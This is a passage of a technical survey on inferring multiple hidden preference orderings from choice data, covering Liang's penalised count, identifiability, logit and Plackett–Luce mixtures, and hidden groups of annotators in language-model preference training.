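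The count can also be too low. Imagine someone who takes the most moral option if it meets a certain moral standard, and otherwise takes whatever benefits him most. He uses two rankings, but a single ranking explains all his choices. It puts the options that meet the standard first, in order of morality, and then the rest in order of personal benefit.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. Two orderings explain the frog's legs case convincingly partly because it is easy to describe when each applies, but the count doesn't reflect this. One response is to restrict which orderings can appear together. Petralia (2026), in *A measure of choice irrationality based on opposite judgements*, derives them all from one preference by moving its top few options to the bottom in reverse order. For example, a dieter ranks yogurt above sorbet and sorbet above ice cream. The dieter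 follows this ranking when choosing between any two of them, but takes the sorbet when all three are available. Moving the yogurt to the bottom explains the lapse, so the dieter's score is 1, the number of options moved. This restriction still excludes no choice function, because every option comes first in one of the rearranged orderings. As with the count of orderings, almost all choice functions get the highest possible score.

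### Putting a price on each ordering

Liang allows for several orderings and for errors at the same time. Let *ε<sub>k</sub>* be the number of choices that remain unexplained by the best set of *k* orderings. Her method picks the number of orderings that solves

$$\min_{k}\; \left[\, k + \lambda\, \varepsilon_k \,\right]$$

An extra ordering adds 1 to the total and subtracts λ for each choice it explains that would otherwise count as an error, so it is worth including if it explains more than 1/λ such choices. If λ is 0.05, for example, it has to explain more than 20. If λ is above 1, a single choice is enough to justify another ordering, and the method gives the same answer as Kalai and colleagues. If λ is below 1/*ε*<sub>1</sub>, even an ordering that explained every remaining choice would add more to the total than it subtracted, and the answer is Houtman and Maks's single ordering. The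 analyst has to set λ in advance.

Liang illustrates the method with a version of the frog's legs restaurant that has ten main dishes, ranging from easy to hard to cook. Diners prefer the harder dishes when frog's legs are on the menu and the easier ones otherwise. They choose from randomly drawn menus, with logit noise (σ = 1/2). The analyst does not know that there are two preferences. For each possible number of orderings, the analyst calculates how many of the recorded choices the best set of that size would leave unexplained.

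| Orderings | Expected share unexplained | Reduction from the last ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – |
| 2 | 7% | 46 points |
| 3 | 4% | 3 points |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3 points |

The method returns two orderings whenever λ sets the share of the record that an ordering must explain between about 3% and 46%. Houtman and Maks's method would class more than half the meals as errors, although the diners usually took the dish they liked best. A method that allows no errors would instead count noise as preferences and find more orderings as the record gets longer. Six orderings still leave 0.04% of choices unexplained, and in a long enough record the diners will eventually take each of the ten dishes from the full menu, which requires ten orderings.

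The method works here because all the choices that follow a second preference fit one ordering, while no single ordering explains many of the diners' errors. For example, one diner takes the second-easiest dish instead of the easiest, and another takes the third-hardest instead of the hardest.

The difference is clear only when there are enough options. Suppose a diner picks at random from the ten dishes, with menus drawn in the same way. Over a long record, one ordering explains 22% of his choices, a second explains another 22%, and a third explains at most 20% more, so the gains do not drop sharply after the second. If there are only three dishes, and the four menus of two or three dishes are equally common, one ordering leaves 54% of his random choices unexplained, two leave 8%, and three leave none. These figures are very close to those for the two real preferences in the restaurant,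 although this diner has no preference. With so few dishes, many random choices fit the same ordering by chance.

### When the count is right

Liang's main theorem states conditions under which the method finds the true number of orderings, *K*. It relies on a stronger form of inconsistency, the *k*-fold violation of choice consistency. This is a group of *k* choices in which the chooser took a different option each time, although all *k* options were on every menu. For example, a diner who is offered spicy, mild and soup on three days and takes a different one each day produces a threefold violation. No single ordering can explain any two of these choices, because each chosen option would have to rank above the other. A *k*-fold violation therefore needs *k* orderings, unless some of the choices were errors.

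The differentiation parameter *d* measures how often the true preferences alone produce *K*-fold violations. If we divide an error-free record into as many separate *K*-fold violations as possible, *d* is the long-run number of these violations per recorded choice. Each violation uses *K* choices, so *d* cannot be greater than 1/*K*. In the canteen, if one error-free subagent takes the spicy meal on 60 days in a hundred and the other takes the mild meal on 40, we can pair each mild day with a different spicy day. That makes 40 pairs, so *d* is 0.4. If the second subagent were rarely in charge, or the two nearly always faced menus on which they agreed, *d* would be close to zero.

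Let *p* be an upper limit on the probability of an error in any one choice, and let *n* be the number of choices in the record. The analyst picks a share $\tilde{p}$ that satisfies

$$p \;<\; \tilde{p} \;<\; d\,(1-p)^K$$

and sets λ to $1/(\tilde{p}\,n)$, so that an ordering has to explain at least a share $\tilde{p}$ of the record. Liang proves that the probability of finding exactly *K* orderings then approaches 1 as the record grows.

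The lower limit keeps the analyst from counting errors as preferences. In a long record the share of errors is at most about *p*, so even an ordering that explained all of them would add a larger penalty than it removed. The upper limit keeps the analyst from dismissing a real preference as error. A *K*-fold violation remains intact if none of its *K* choices was an error, which has a probability of at least (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. If the analyst uses one ordering too few, every intact violation will contain at least one unexplained choice, and the penalties for these choices will add up to more than the penalty for the missing ordering.

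The proof treats the count as a graph-colouring problem. Each choice is a dot, and two dots are joined if no single ordering can make both choices best. Joined dots must have different colours, and each colour stands for one ordering. Sometimes every pair of choices is compatible but three together are not, as when a diner takes spicy over mild, mild over soup, and soup over spicy. Liang therefore uses a hypergraph, in which a single link can join three or more dots that must not all have the same colour. In these terms, Houtman and Maks look for the largest set of dots that one colour can cover, while Kalai and colleagues look for the fewest colours that cover every dot. A *K*-fold violation is a cluster of *K* dots all joined to one another, so it needs *K* colours. Errors can change which dots are joined, but if they are rare, most of these clusters remain.

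In *What Types are There?*, Cosaert (2019) uses the same idea to sort people into groups with a common preference. He shows that the smallest number of groups that separates every conflicting pair of choices equals the graph's chromatic number, which is the fewest colours needed to give every two connected points different colours. He applies the method to data on how much people in the Netherlands work.

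When there are many preferences, the theorem applies only if the error rate is low. Because *d* is at most 1/*K*, no suitable $\tilde{p}$ exists unless *p* is less than (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>/*K*. Even if the preferences differ as much as possible, the error rate must be below about 27% for two preferences, 11% for five and 6% for ten.

In the canteen tally, the number of orderings found depends on the analyst's assumption about errors. One ordering leaves the 40 mild days in every hundred unexplained, and a second explains them all. An analyst who sets $\tilde{p}$ at 10% will therefore find two orderings, and one who sets it at 50% will find one. Each value satisfies the theorem's condition if that analyst's account of the diner is true. The condition requires $\tilde{p}$ to be below 40% if he is two error-free subagents, and between 40% and 60% if he is one agent who errs on 40% of days.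 The theorem does not help the analyst decide which account to believe.

It also does not apply if errors are frequent and follow the same pattern. A diner who overlooks the mild meal whenever soup is next to it will take the spicy meal each time, and one extra preference ordering may explain all of these choices. If these choices make up more than the share $\tilde{p}$ of the record, the method counts the oversight as a preference.

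### Danish milk

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, found that four or five preferences were enough to explain all the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. The data contain one purchase per household, recording how much of each of six kinds of milk the household bought in a month and at what prices. As in Houtman and Maks's method, a purchase counts as preferred to any other recorded purchase that would have cost no more at the same prices.

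Liang reanalysed their results to see how strong the evidence was for each of the five orderings. Her method uses a parameter $\tilde{p}$, the share of purchases that an ordering has to explain. The last column of the table below gives the values of $\tilde{p}$ that lead to each answer.

| Orderings | Purchases unexplained | Newly explained | Required share that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
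| 1 | 179 | – | Above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | Below 1.6% |

Liang suggests setting the required share slightly above the expected error rate. If errors affect about 5% of the purchases, an ordering must explain about 25 of the 500, and the method returns three orderings. The fourth explains only 18 more purchases and the fifth 8. To accept all five, the analyst would have to believe that fewer than 1.6% of the purchases were errors. Liang concludes that the last two orderings are better understood as errors.

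This argument against the fourth and fifth orderings is persuasive, because a month of recorded purchases by hundreds of households could easily contain 26 mistakes. The case for exactly three orderings is weaker, because an analyst who expected errors in 12% of purchases would settle on two. The counts also come from an approximate algorithm, which may overstate how many purchases each set of orderings leaves unexplained, although Crawford and Pendakur's other calculations indicate that the inaccuracy is small.

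Each household appears only once, so the three orderings describe differences between households. To find several preferences inside one household, researchers need records of its repeated purchases. Some have tested such records from people who share a budget.

### Why the orderings themselves stay hidden

An analyst who counts the subagents correctly may still not know what they want. Liang calls a set of orderings identifiable if it perfectly explains some record of choices that no other set of the same size or smaller perfectly explains. She proves that no set of three or more orderings is identifiable, even if the chooser never makes an error and the analyst sees every choice that each ordering could produce.

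Her example has two orderings of three options, which can be the canteen's spicy, medium and mild meals. One subagent ranks them spicy, medium, mild, and the other ranks them medium, spicy, mild. We can then replace the second subagent with one who ranks them medium, mild, spicy.

| Menu | Choices that the original pair can make | Choices that the altered pair can make |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy, medium, mild | Spicy or medium | Spicy or medium |
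| Spicy, medium | Spicy or medium | Spicy or medium |
| Medium, mild | Medium | Medium |
| Spicy, mild | Spicy | Spicy or mild |

The altered pair can explain every choice the original pair makes. When the original second subagent takes the spicy meal over the mild one, the analyst can credit the choice to the first subagent, who would have taken it too. The record therefore never shows how the second subagent ranks spicy food against mild. A method that penalises only the number of orderings scores the two pairs equally, although the altered pair also allows a choice that never happens.

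The same substitution is possible whenever one ordering's first option is not last in another. The analyst can move that option to the bottom of the other ordering, because the ordering that ranks it first will explain every choice of it. The substitution is impossible only if each ordering's first option is last in all the others. Two orderings can meet this condition, and Liang proves that such pairs are identifiable. Three cannot, because the first options of two orderings would both have to be last in the third.

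An analyst can still recover which choices the orderings allow from each menu. Liang replaces the penalty on the number of orderings with one on the number of different choices they allow. In the example, the original pair allows six choices and the altered pair seven, so the new penalty favours the original. She proves that this method finds the right set of choices in a long record, provided errors are rare and every genuine choice occurs more often than all the errors together. Different sets of orderings may still allow the same choices.

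Counting preferences also does not show how much they differ. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, measures the difference between two people's preferences by their Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. In the canteen example, the first subagent disagrees with the original second subagent about one of the three pairs (spicy and medium) and with the altered second subagent about two. Surana has a separate record of each person's choices, but each record shows only part of that person's ranking, so she calculates the smallest and largest distances compatible with the records. Using American household survey data, she sorted people into groups with similar preferences, and these groups predicted purchases more accurately than groups based on observed characteristics.

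### Labels for the context of each choice

In the canteen example, the analyst could discover the hidden ranking if they knew which subagent was in charge each day. Suppose the spicy-food lover always decides on weekdays and the medium-food lover at weekends. If the diner chooses the spicy meal over the mild one at a weekend, the analyst can no longer attribute the choice to the weekday subagent. The choice contradicts the altered ordering of medium, mild, spicy but is consistent with the original ordering.

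Liang's version of the method for labelled data assigns one ordering to each context, and several contexts can share an ordering. It minimises the number of different orderings plus λ times the number of choices that contradict the ordering assigned to their context. In one of her examples, the labels divide people into four groups by sex and by whether they are over 65, but only age affects their preferences. With enough data, the method assigns the same ordering to men and women in the same age group, so it finds two orderings rather than four. She proves that under certain conditions the method recovers the exact ordering for every context. This result no longer depends on the number of orderings, so the method can recover three or more.

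The theorem's conditions are strict. Let α be the frequency of the rarest combination of context, menu and correct choice. The error rate *p* must be less than α(1 − *p*)/2. With three dishes, four equally common menus and two equally common contexts, each combination has a frequency of one eighth, so the error rate must be below 6%. With ten dishes, there are 1,013 menus of two or more, and the error rate must be below about one in 4,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work well even when they aren't met.

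Liang's simulations give some idea of how the method with labels performs on short records. In one, a chooser with four options had opposite preferences in two contexts and made hardly any errors. Liang fitted each method to 20 choices, used it to predict 100 new ones, and averaged the results over ten runs. A single ordering predicted 47% of the new choices correctly. The method with labels predicted 95% when each ordering had to explain at least 10% of the record. Raising that minimum to 30% lowered its accuracy to 78%, because the method then sometimes missed the second preference.

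In the other simulation, the chooser had a single, noisier preference in all five contexts. Fitting a separate ordering to each context gave 64% correct predictions, because some of the orderings reflected errors. Liang's method reached 77% with the 10% requirement and 84% with the 30% requirement. The stricter requirement therefore improved predictions when there was one preference but worsened them when there were two, so the analyst still has to choose λ even with labels.

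Real records often come with usable labels. Liang cites work by Einav and colleagues on choices in six areas of personal finance, where the area of each decision can serve as its label. A single attitude to risk could account for all the choices of only about 30% of the people. In the restaurant, the presence of frog's legs can also serve as a label, if the analyst thinks of using it.

The labels help only if a single preference governs each context. If the canteen's two subagents draw lots every morning, labelling days as weekdays or weekends doesn't separate their preferences, because each label contains the same mixture as the whole record. Finer labels make it more likely that one preference governs each context, but they leave fewer choices in each. An analyst who gives every choice its own label can explain any record with no errors.

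## Choice frequencies across different menus

Suppose an analyst knows the exact probability of each option being chosen from every menu, so there is no sampling error. A canteen serves a spicy, a medium and a mild meal, and sometimes one of them runs out. One diner has two subagents. The first ranks the meals spicy, medium, mild, the second ranks them mild, medium, spicy, and neither makes mistakes. Each day, one of the two is selected at random, with equal probability, to choose the meal, regardless of what is on the menu. Another diner is a single agent who doesn't care which meal he eats and picks at random.

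| Menu | Two subagents | Indifferent diner |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy, medium | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Medium, mild | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Spicy, mild | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Spicy, medium, mild | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The two diners behave identically on every menu of two, so two-way choices can't tell them apart, no matter how many we observe. Choices from the full menu can tell them apart because neither subagent ever ranks the medium meal first.

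### Luce's ratio rule

The indifferent diner is a logit agent whose utilities are all equal. For any logit agent, the probabilities of two options *x* and *y* on a menu *A* satisfy

$$\frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(y \mid A)} = e^{(u(x)-u(y))/\sigma}$$

because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the rest of the menu, so the ratio must be the same on every menu that offers both options. This is Luce's ratio rule, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Conversely, any positive probabilities that obey the rule fit some logit agent.

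The two subagents do not keep the ratio of medium to spicy meals constant across menus. The ratio is 1 when only those two meals are available and 0 on the full menu.

Mixtures generally break the rule because a new option draws mainly from the subagents who like that kind of option. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) gives the example of researchers deciding where to submit papers. Suppose 60% work on computer vision and choose the vision conference, and the rest choose a machine-learning conference. When a second machine-learning conference opens, the vision researchers have no reason to move, so we expect shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. A single logit agent with those shares would have chosen the vision conference 75% of the time before the new one opened, because 75 to 25 is the same ratio as 60 to 20.

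On menus of two, the rule amounts to Xing's condition that the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single logit chooser cannot in general represent a mixture of logit choosers, even on pairs. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from Clithero's snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. A single logit agent with those frequencies would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but participants did so only 61% of the time.

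Choices that obey the rule could still come from a coalition. Each morning, the coalition could rank the meals by drawing them from a bag one by one, with each remaining meal's chance proportional to its weight, $e^{u/\sigma}$. This way of generating rankings is called the Plackett–Luce model. Among the meals on any menu, the probability that *x* is drawn first is its weight divided by the menu's total weight, which is the logit formula. A coalition that follows its ranking without error therefore matches a single logit agent on every menu. For the indifferent diner, the coalition has six subagents, one for each possible ranking of the three meals, and each is in charge equally often.

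### One agent with opposed errors

If a diner's choices break the ratio rule, he is not a single logit agent, but he could still be a single agent with a different kind of noise. Logit errors are independent across meals, whereas a diner's errors may be correlated. Suppose a single diner likes the medium meal best, valuing it at 0.5 and the spicy and mild meals at 0. Each morning he misjudges how much heat he is in the mood for. On half the days he overrates the spicy meal by 1 and underrates the mild one by 1, and on the other days he does the reverse. The spicy, medium and mild meals therefore seem to him to be worth 1, 0.5 and −1 on half the days, and −1, 0.5 and 1 on the others. If he takes whichever available meal seems best, his choice probabilities are exactly those of the two subagents on every menu.

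The two accounts have different implications for the diner's welfare. If he has two subagents, he loses nothing if the canteen stops serving the medium meal on days when it has the other two. If he is one agent with opposed errors, he should eat the medium meal every day, although he never chooses it from the full menu. But his choices would be the same if he valued the medium meal at −0.5, which would make it the worst of the three, so the analyst cannot tell from the frequencies whether it is the best or the worst.

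Both accounts are the same random utility model, with two utility functions that each apply half the time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists three interpretations of such models: noise in how a person perceives the options, temporary changes in taste, and differences between people in a population. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) also allows its "types" to be different people or different states of one person. The model contains only the utility functions and their probabilities, so a more complete record of choice frequencies would not help distinguish these interpretations.

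The analyst can still ask how plausible the errors are. One misjudgement about heat could easily push the values of spicy and mild food in opposite directions. Errors about ten unrelated dishes that always combined to produce the same two rankings would be harder to explain. But this argument requires knowing how people misjudge food, which the analyst cannot learn from the choice frequencies.

### How far the frequencies determine the orderings

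Setting aside what the orderings represent, we can ask whether the frequencies determine which orderings there are and how often each applies. With three options they do. Suppose that on a certain day the diner would take the medium meal if only medium and mild were available, but not from the full menu. His ordering that day must be spicy, medium, mild. The probability of that ordering is therefore

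$$P(\text{medium} \mid \text{medium, mild}) - P(\text{medium} \mid \text{all three})$$

This probability is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for the diner with two subagents and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for the indifferent diner. The same subtraction with the meals relabelled gives the probabilities of the other five orderings.

With four options, the frequencies may no longer be enough. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice probabilities do not in general determine the distribution of preferences. The standard example has options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and two coalitions, each made up of two subagents, each of whom decides half the time.

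| | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *a*, *d*, *c* |
| Coalition 2 | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* |

In both coalitions, if *a* and *b* are both on the menu, the diner takes each with probability 1/2, and if only one of them is, he always takes it. The same holds for *c* and *d* when neither *a* nor *b* is on the menu. The coalitions therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, and the analyst cannot tell from them whether the subagent who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *c* to *d*. A coalition of four subagents, one for each ordering in the table and each in charge a quarter of the time, would fit equally well, so the analyst cannot identify the number of subagents either. If the diner wrote down his full ranking each morning, the analyst could tell all three coalitions apart.

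Economists have found several ways to restore uniqueness. As *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* recounts, Turansick worked out exactly which choice probabilities have only one representation. Other researchers restrict the preferences. Apesteguia and colleagues put the options in a known order and assume "single-crossing", which means that the subagents can also be ordered so that each favours options at one end of the scale at least as much as the subagent before. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* run from spiciest to mildest, only Coalition 1 satisfies this, because the subagent who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *c* to *d*. Suleymanov assumes that, once we know which options are at the top of a ranking, their order is independent of the order of the rest, which selects the coalition of four. When an analyst gets a unique answer by restricting preferences, the number of subagents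 therefore depends on the assumption used.

### When a new option makes another more popular

Under a random utility model, the diner satisfies choice consistency on any given day, so adding soup to the menu cannot make him more likely to take the spicy meal. The probability of choosing an option can only fall or stay the same as the menu grows. This property, called regularity, is the probabilistic counterpart of choice consistency. With three options, any frequencies that satisfy regularity fit some random utility model, because the subtraction above never gives a negative number. With four or more, the frequencies must meet further conditions to fit one.

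People sometimes violate regularity. In the attraction effect, which Huber and colleagues described in 1982, adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not than another, makes the first one more popular. In the canteen, the added option might be a second spicy meal at the same price with a smaller portion. If the share of the original spicy meal then rises from 50% to 60%, the diner cannot be two subagents with fixed odds of being in charge. He cannot be a single agent with opposed errors either, unless his errors depend on the menu.

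The remaining explanations include both single agents and coalitions. A single diner may infer from the smaller portion that the original is good value, as the restaurant customer inferred something about the kitchen from the frog's legs. In a coalition, the odds that the lover of spicy food takes charge may depend on what is available, or the subagents may decide jointly. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* models a maximising self combined with a randomising one. An extended version, in which some products are randomly unavailable, can account for the attraction effect. The basic version cannot, because it is a random utility model. A violation of regularity is therefore strong evidence against a coalition with fixed odds, but it is not evidence that there is only one agent.

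### Subagents who also make mistakes

So far the subagents have been free of error. If each makes logit errors of its own, the diner's choices follow a mixture of logit models. With two subagents, the probability of *x* on menu *A* is

$$P(x \mid A) = \mu\,\frac{a(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} a(y)} + (1-\mu)\,\frac{b(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} b(y)}$$

where *μ* is the share of choices that the first subagent makes, and *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the weights that the subagents give to *x*. Each weight is the exponential of a utility divided by σ, so multiplying all of a subagent's weights by the same number changes nothing.

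Chierichetti and colleagues show why menus of two are not enough to recover these weights. In one coalition, the first subagent gives the spicy, medium and mild meals weights of 10, 1 and 1/10, and the second gives them 1/10, 1 and 10. In another coalition, the first subagent gives them 10, 1 and 10, and the second gives them 1/10, 1 and 1/10. If the subagents in each coalition decide equally often, both coalitions choose each meal half the time from any menu of two. From the full menu, the first coalition chooses the medium meal 9% of the time and the second 44%, compared with 33% for the indifferent diner. If we replace 10 with larger and larger numbers, the first coalition approaches the error-free pair.

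They also prove that when two logit subagents share control equally, choice frequencies from menus of two and three options always determine both sets of weights, however many options there are in total. This can fail when the shares are unequal. Suppose the canteen has a curry and several other dishes, and every subagent gives each of the other dishes a weight of 1.

| | Weight of curry for the subagent in charge 2/3 of the time | Weight for the other subagent | Curry's share on menus of two | On menus of three | On menus of four |
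|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition 1 | 4/9 | 64 | 53.3% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| Coalition 2 | 4 | 0 | 53.3% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

In Coalition 1, the subagent usually in charge likes curry less than the other dishes, while in Coalition 2 it likes curry more. An analyst who saw only menus of two and three dishes could not tell the coalitions apart. Even on menus of four, their choice frequencies differ by little more than two percentage points, so distinguishing them would take thousands of observations.

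Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, proves that such failures are mathematically rare. For two logit subagents with any shares, the weights that have a twin form a set of zero volume, so weights drawn at random would almost certainly have no twin. Tang conjectures from numerical experiments that two subagents never have a twin when there are at least four options and the analyst knows their shares.

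*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that choices from menus of two can be enough to identify two logit subagents if there are enough options. With *n* options, there are 2*n* − 1 unknowns, made up of *n* − 1 relative weights for each subagent and the share of control. Four options make six pairs, too few for seven unknowns. Five options make ten pairs for nine unknowns, and the paper proves that the solution is then unique except on a set of zero volume. Exactly opposed subagents who share control equally belong to this set, because their combined choices split evenly on every pair, however strong their tastes are.

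An analyst can handle more subagents with full rankings than with single choices. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove that when rankings come from a mixture of *k* Plackett–Luce models over 2*k* − 1 options or fewer, some mixtures produce the same distribution of rankings as another mixture with different weights. The proof considers subagents who each single out the same option and treat all the others as equally good. Only the position of that option in a ranking is then informative, and it has at most 2*k* − 1 possible values. The ranking distributions of 2*k* different subagents therefore cannot be linearly independent, and the subagents can be chosen so that a mixture of *k* of them produces the same distribution of rankings as a mixture of the other *k*.

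The table below collects the positive results. "Almost all" means all except a set of zero volume, and *m* is the number of options.

| Data | Subagents | Options needed | Unique for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus of two | Two logit | 5 | Almost all weights |
| Menus of three | Two logit | 4 | Almost all weights |
| Menus of two and three | Two logit, equal shares | 3 | All weights |
| All menus | Two logit, unequal shares | 3 | Almost all weights |
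| Full rankings | Two Plackett–Luce | 4 | All weights |
| Full rankings | Up to ⌊(*m* − 2)/2⌋! Plackett–Luce | 6 | Almost all weights |

The last formula allows up to two subagents with six options, six with eight and 24 with ten. In a well-known analysis of an Irish election, Gormley and Murphy fitted four Plackett–Luce models to rankings of five candidates and interpreted them as four blocs of voters. Five candidates are too few for either of Zhao and colleagues' uniqueness results to cover four blocs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of four blocs might fit the votes equally well, although they do not show that one does.

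These results all assume that the analyst knows the number of subagents, or at least an upper limit, and that the subagents' errors have the logit form. Both assumptions matter because a mixture of enough logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like, a result that Chierichetti and colleagues credit to McFadden and Train. The choices of the single diner who misjudges his appetite for heat also follow a random utility model. An analyst who fitted a mixture to his choices would find two logit subagents with almost no noise, and the estimates would be unique.

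### Two-way and three-way comparisons

Language model developers face this problem when they train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Usually each annotator sees two answers and picks the better one, and the developer fits a single reward function to everyone's choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* whether such data can reveal hidden groups of annotators if each annotator makes only one choice.

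In their model, each answer has features such as relevance and style. An annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the annotator chooses with logit noise. Suppose half the annotators have weights *β* and the other half have −*β*. If one group chooses an answer from a pair 80% of the time, the other chooses it 20% of the time, so overall every pair splits evenly. This is true for any *β*, so two-way choices cannot show how strong the opposed tastes are, or even whether they exist.

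Choices among three meals can distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from a population with no preference. Suppose the only feature is heat, with values of 1, 0 and −1 for the spicy, medium and mild meals. If nobody cares about heat, the medium meal gets a third of the choices. With weights of 1 and −1 in the two groups, it gets 24%, and with weights of 2 and −2, it gets 12%. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox and colleagues that generalises this. If annotators choose among at least three options, the frequencies determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough in every direction, that annotators' tastes are unrelated to the options they see, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

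Zhang and colleagues' result for menus of two is compatible with this because they assume exactly two subagents, while Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of tastes, including any number of groups whose opposing tastes cancel out.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, who chose the phrases that suited them best from a set of 990. Each annotator made only one choice. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each was shared by 30% of the annotators. An algorithm sorted the annotators into groups and trained a language model for each group. The table shows how accurately the model that best suited each personality predicted that personality's choices.

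| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Large data set with true groups labelled | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but only modestly. The theorem applies to unlimited data and does not establish how much an algorithm can learn from a limited sample. Fitting a mixture is also hard, and the researchers note that their algorithm is sensitive to its starting point.

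An even split can also arise when people see no difference between two answers but the form requires them to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* separates this indifference from lasting differences in taste between annotators, and examines when the data are enough to tell them apart.

Ignoring hidden groups can lead a developer to train a model that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but a standard training method ranks medium summaries first because they win slightly more comparisons. Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous two-way choices cannot determine the average reward, so even a better analysis would need more information about who made which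 choices.

### Different tastes or difficult comparisons

The snack frequencies break Luce's ratio rule, but Si points out at least two possible explanations. The participants may have had different tastes, or KitKat and Fruit Snacks may be hard to compare because they are so different. She illustrates the first explanation with a population that makes no errors and reproduces all three frequencies.

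| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

Si developed a test that separates the explanations where possible. Her baseline model assigns each option a utility and lets the choice probability depend only on the two utilities, with larger gaps producing more consistent choices, as in logit choice. To allow for difficult comparisons, another model requires only that a person choose the better option at least half the time, and lets the exact frequency vary from pair to pair. To allow for different tastes, Si keeps the baseline model for each person but lets people differ. Such a population can produce exactly the weighted averages of the frequencies that single people can produce. The test measures how far the observed frequencies are from this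 set and checks whether sampling error could explain the distance.

Some patterns fit only one explanation. Suppose A is chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce these frequencies, but a population whose members have no such difficulty could not. If nobody makes errors, at most 10% prefer B to A and at most 10% prefer C to B, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. Adding errors that depend only on the gap in utility does not lower this 80% minimum.

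Now suppose A is chosen over B 2/3 of the time, B over C 2/3 of the time, and A over C 1/3 of the time. Three equally large groups with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B produce these frequencies without any errors. One person with a fixed utility for each option cannot, however difficult the comparisons are, because the best option would have to win at least half the time against each of the others.

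This cycle is one of the few patterns in two-way choices that count directly in favour of a coalition. Three subagents taking turns could produce it in one diner's choices, but a single agent with a fixed ranking whose errors only added noise could not. In Xing's model of attention, however, a single agent can produce a cycle if defaults pull it towards particular options, so the analyst would have to rule out such defaults first.

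Si applied the test to the snack experiment and to Prashnani and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged how similar images were. In both, the model with different tastes and no difficult comparisons accounted for more of the observed patterns than the model with a single taste and difficult comparisons. It also ruled out more randomly generated patterns, so its better fit did not come from greater flexibility. Both data sets pool many participants, so the differences in taste may well be between people, as in the Danish milk data.

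### Starting from a list of types

An analyst who already knows which types of subagent might be present may need only one menu to find out how often each is in charge. In the model of Kops and colleagues, the analyst knows which options each type could choose, for example that a vegan never chooses meat. They prove that the analyst can identify the types' shares, with exceptions of zero volume, if and only if every type can be matched to a different option that it might choose. The result takes each type's choice probabilities as fixed, but whether a match exists depends only on which of those probabilities are zero.

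Suppose the list consists of the lover of spicy food, the lover of mild food and the indifferent diner. On the full menu, we can match them to the spicy, mild and medium meals respectively. Only the indifferent diner chooses the medium meal, and does so a third of the time. If the medium meal is chosen on 10% of days, the indifferent diner must therefore be in charge on 30% of days. If it is never chosen, the indifferent diner is absent.

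If the single agent whose errors are opposed replaces the indifferent type, all three types choose only spicy or mild meals from the full menu. With only two options, the three types cannot each be matched to a different one. By Kops and colleagues' theorem, the shares are therefore not identifiable, whatever the choice probabilities are. The one-menu method can measure how often each explanation applies only when the explanations predict different choices, which they do not in this case.

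*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* also starts from a list of selves, one maximising and one randomising. Menus of two and three are enough to recover the model's parameters. Suppose the maximising self ranks the meals spicy, medium, mild and is in charge 40% of the time, while the randomising self gives them equal weights. The better meal in any pair then gets 70%, and on the full menu the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The analyst can work backwards from these shares. Only the randomising self takes the medium or mild meal from the full menu, and it takes them equally often, so their weights are equal. When only these two meals are available, the randomising self therefore takes the mild meal half the time. The maximising self never takes it, so its 30% share means the randomising self is in charge 60% of the time.

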